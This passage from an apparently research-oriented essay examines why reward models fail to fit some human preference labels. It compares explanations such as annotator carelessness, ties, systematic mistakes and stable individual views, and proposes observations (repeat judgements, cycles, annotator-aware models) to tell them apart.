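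Other studies also suggest that inattention is only part of the explanation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave identical answers the top similarity rating in 46 of 48 checks, and their other similarity ratings barely changed when they repeated them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who were asked again gave the same preference only 68% of the time. The studies had different participants and tasks, but the contrast fits Slovic's account, because people may see clearly how two answers differ and still be unsure which difference matters more.

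Labels from annotators who had no preference could account for roughly 10 of the 31 percentage points of error that OpenAssistant's network makes on held-out comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged about 20% of Anthropic's comparisons to be ties. If the original workers had no preference equally often and chose at random, a model that hasn't memorised their labels would get half of those comparisons wrong, or about 10% of the total. A tie can still reflect a person's values, because someone may care a great deal about honesty and find both answers equally honest.

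### What early stopping leaves unexplained

The claim that unfit comparisons show only where training stopped is right about how many there are. A few more epochs would probably have reduced OpenAssistant's 26% without any change in what people valued, so the unfit share is a poor measure of how much people disagree.

The labels that remain unfit are mostly the ones that go against the patterns the model has learned. Researchers can study these labels by scoring each comparison with models that never trained on it, as Verhoeven and colleagues did. The results then don't depend on the number of epochs, because training such models for longer doesn't remove their errors.

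A reward model can still get a held-out comparison wrong because it is too limited to predict the label. If a larger model trained on the same data predicts the label correctly, the label probably follows a pattern that the smaller model couldn't recognise, so it shouldn't be treated as a random labelling error. The pattern may still be a mistake that many labellers share, since a larger model can also be better at predicting what fools people.

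### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Even many anonymous labels for one comparison would not show how many annotators have no preference. If 73% of annotators choose A and 27% choose B, a theorem by Saravanan and colleagues implies that the share with no preference could be anywhere from 0% to 54%. At one extreme, 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. At the other, 46% firmly prefer A, and the remaining 54% have no preference and split evenly between A and B.

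Different observations would separate the possible causes of an unfit label:

| Observation | Careless mistake | Systematic mistake | Lasting view | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges again | Usually reverses the label | Usually repeats it | Usually repeats it | Repeats it half the time |
| The person may decline to choose | Rarely declines | Rarely declines | Rarely declines | Often declines |
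| The model knows who the annotator is | Little change | Fewer errors if only some people make the mistake | Fewer errors | Little change |
| The same person compares three answers in pairs | Few cycles | Few cycles | Few cycles | A cycle in 25% of cases |
| The person learns what they overlooked | Reverses the label | Reverses the label | Repeats the label | Hard to predict |

Training for more epochs isn't in the table because it would eventually fit all four kinds of label, unless they contradict one another.

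Repeating questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of each annotator's items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest repeating 5% to 8%, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating some fitted comparisons would also be important. If people gave the same label again as often on unfit comparisons as on fitted ones, careless mistakes and coin tosses could explain little of the misfit.

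Repeated judgements work better for groups of comparisons than for single ones. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, each comparison had 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated judgements, plus the same number from people who could decline to choose. Their formal guarantee requires about 15,000 repeats for one comparison if the quantities they estimate lie 0.1 from the cut-off for a decision and the developer wants 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures from synthetic data, but real datasets have only a few labels per comparison, so researchers would have to pool similar comparisons, such as all those where a person chose the shorter answer.

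A developer can account for who made each comparison by training several shared reward functions and giving each annotator their own weights on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this approach, called low-rank reward modelling. The model has to be tested on new comparisons by the same people, because personal weights also make it easier to memorise training labels. On the Community Alignment dataset, knowing the annotator might remove an estimated 7% to 16% of errors. This suggests that annotators' lasting views explain some of the misfit, but that most of it has other causes.

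Asking one person to compare three answers in pairs gives information about how firm their ranking is, without a second session. Someone with a firm ranking who makes a careless mistake in 10% of choices forms a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) only about 9% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who chooses at random. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in a population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

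Systematic mistakes are the hardest to distinguish from lasting views, because people repeat both and a model can learn both from an annotator's other labels. To tell them apart, researchers would have to tell annotators what they missed and ask again. For example, an annotator might choose a warm answer that contains a false date. If they switch after learning about the date, the first choice was a mistake. If they still choose the warm answer, they probably care more about warmth than about the date.
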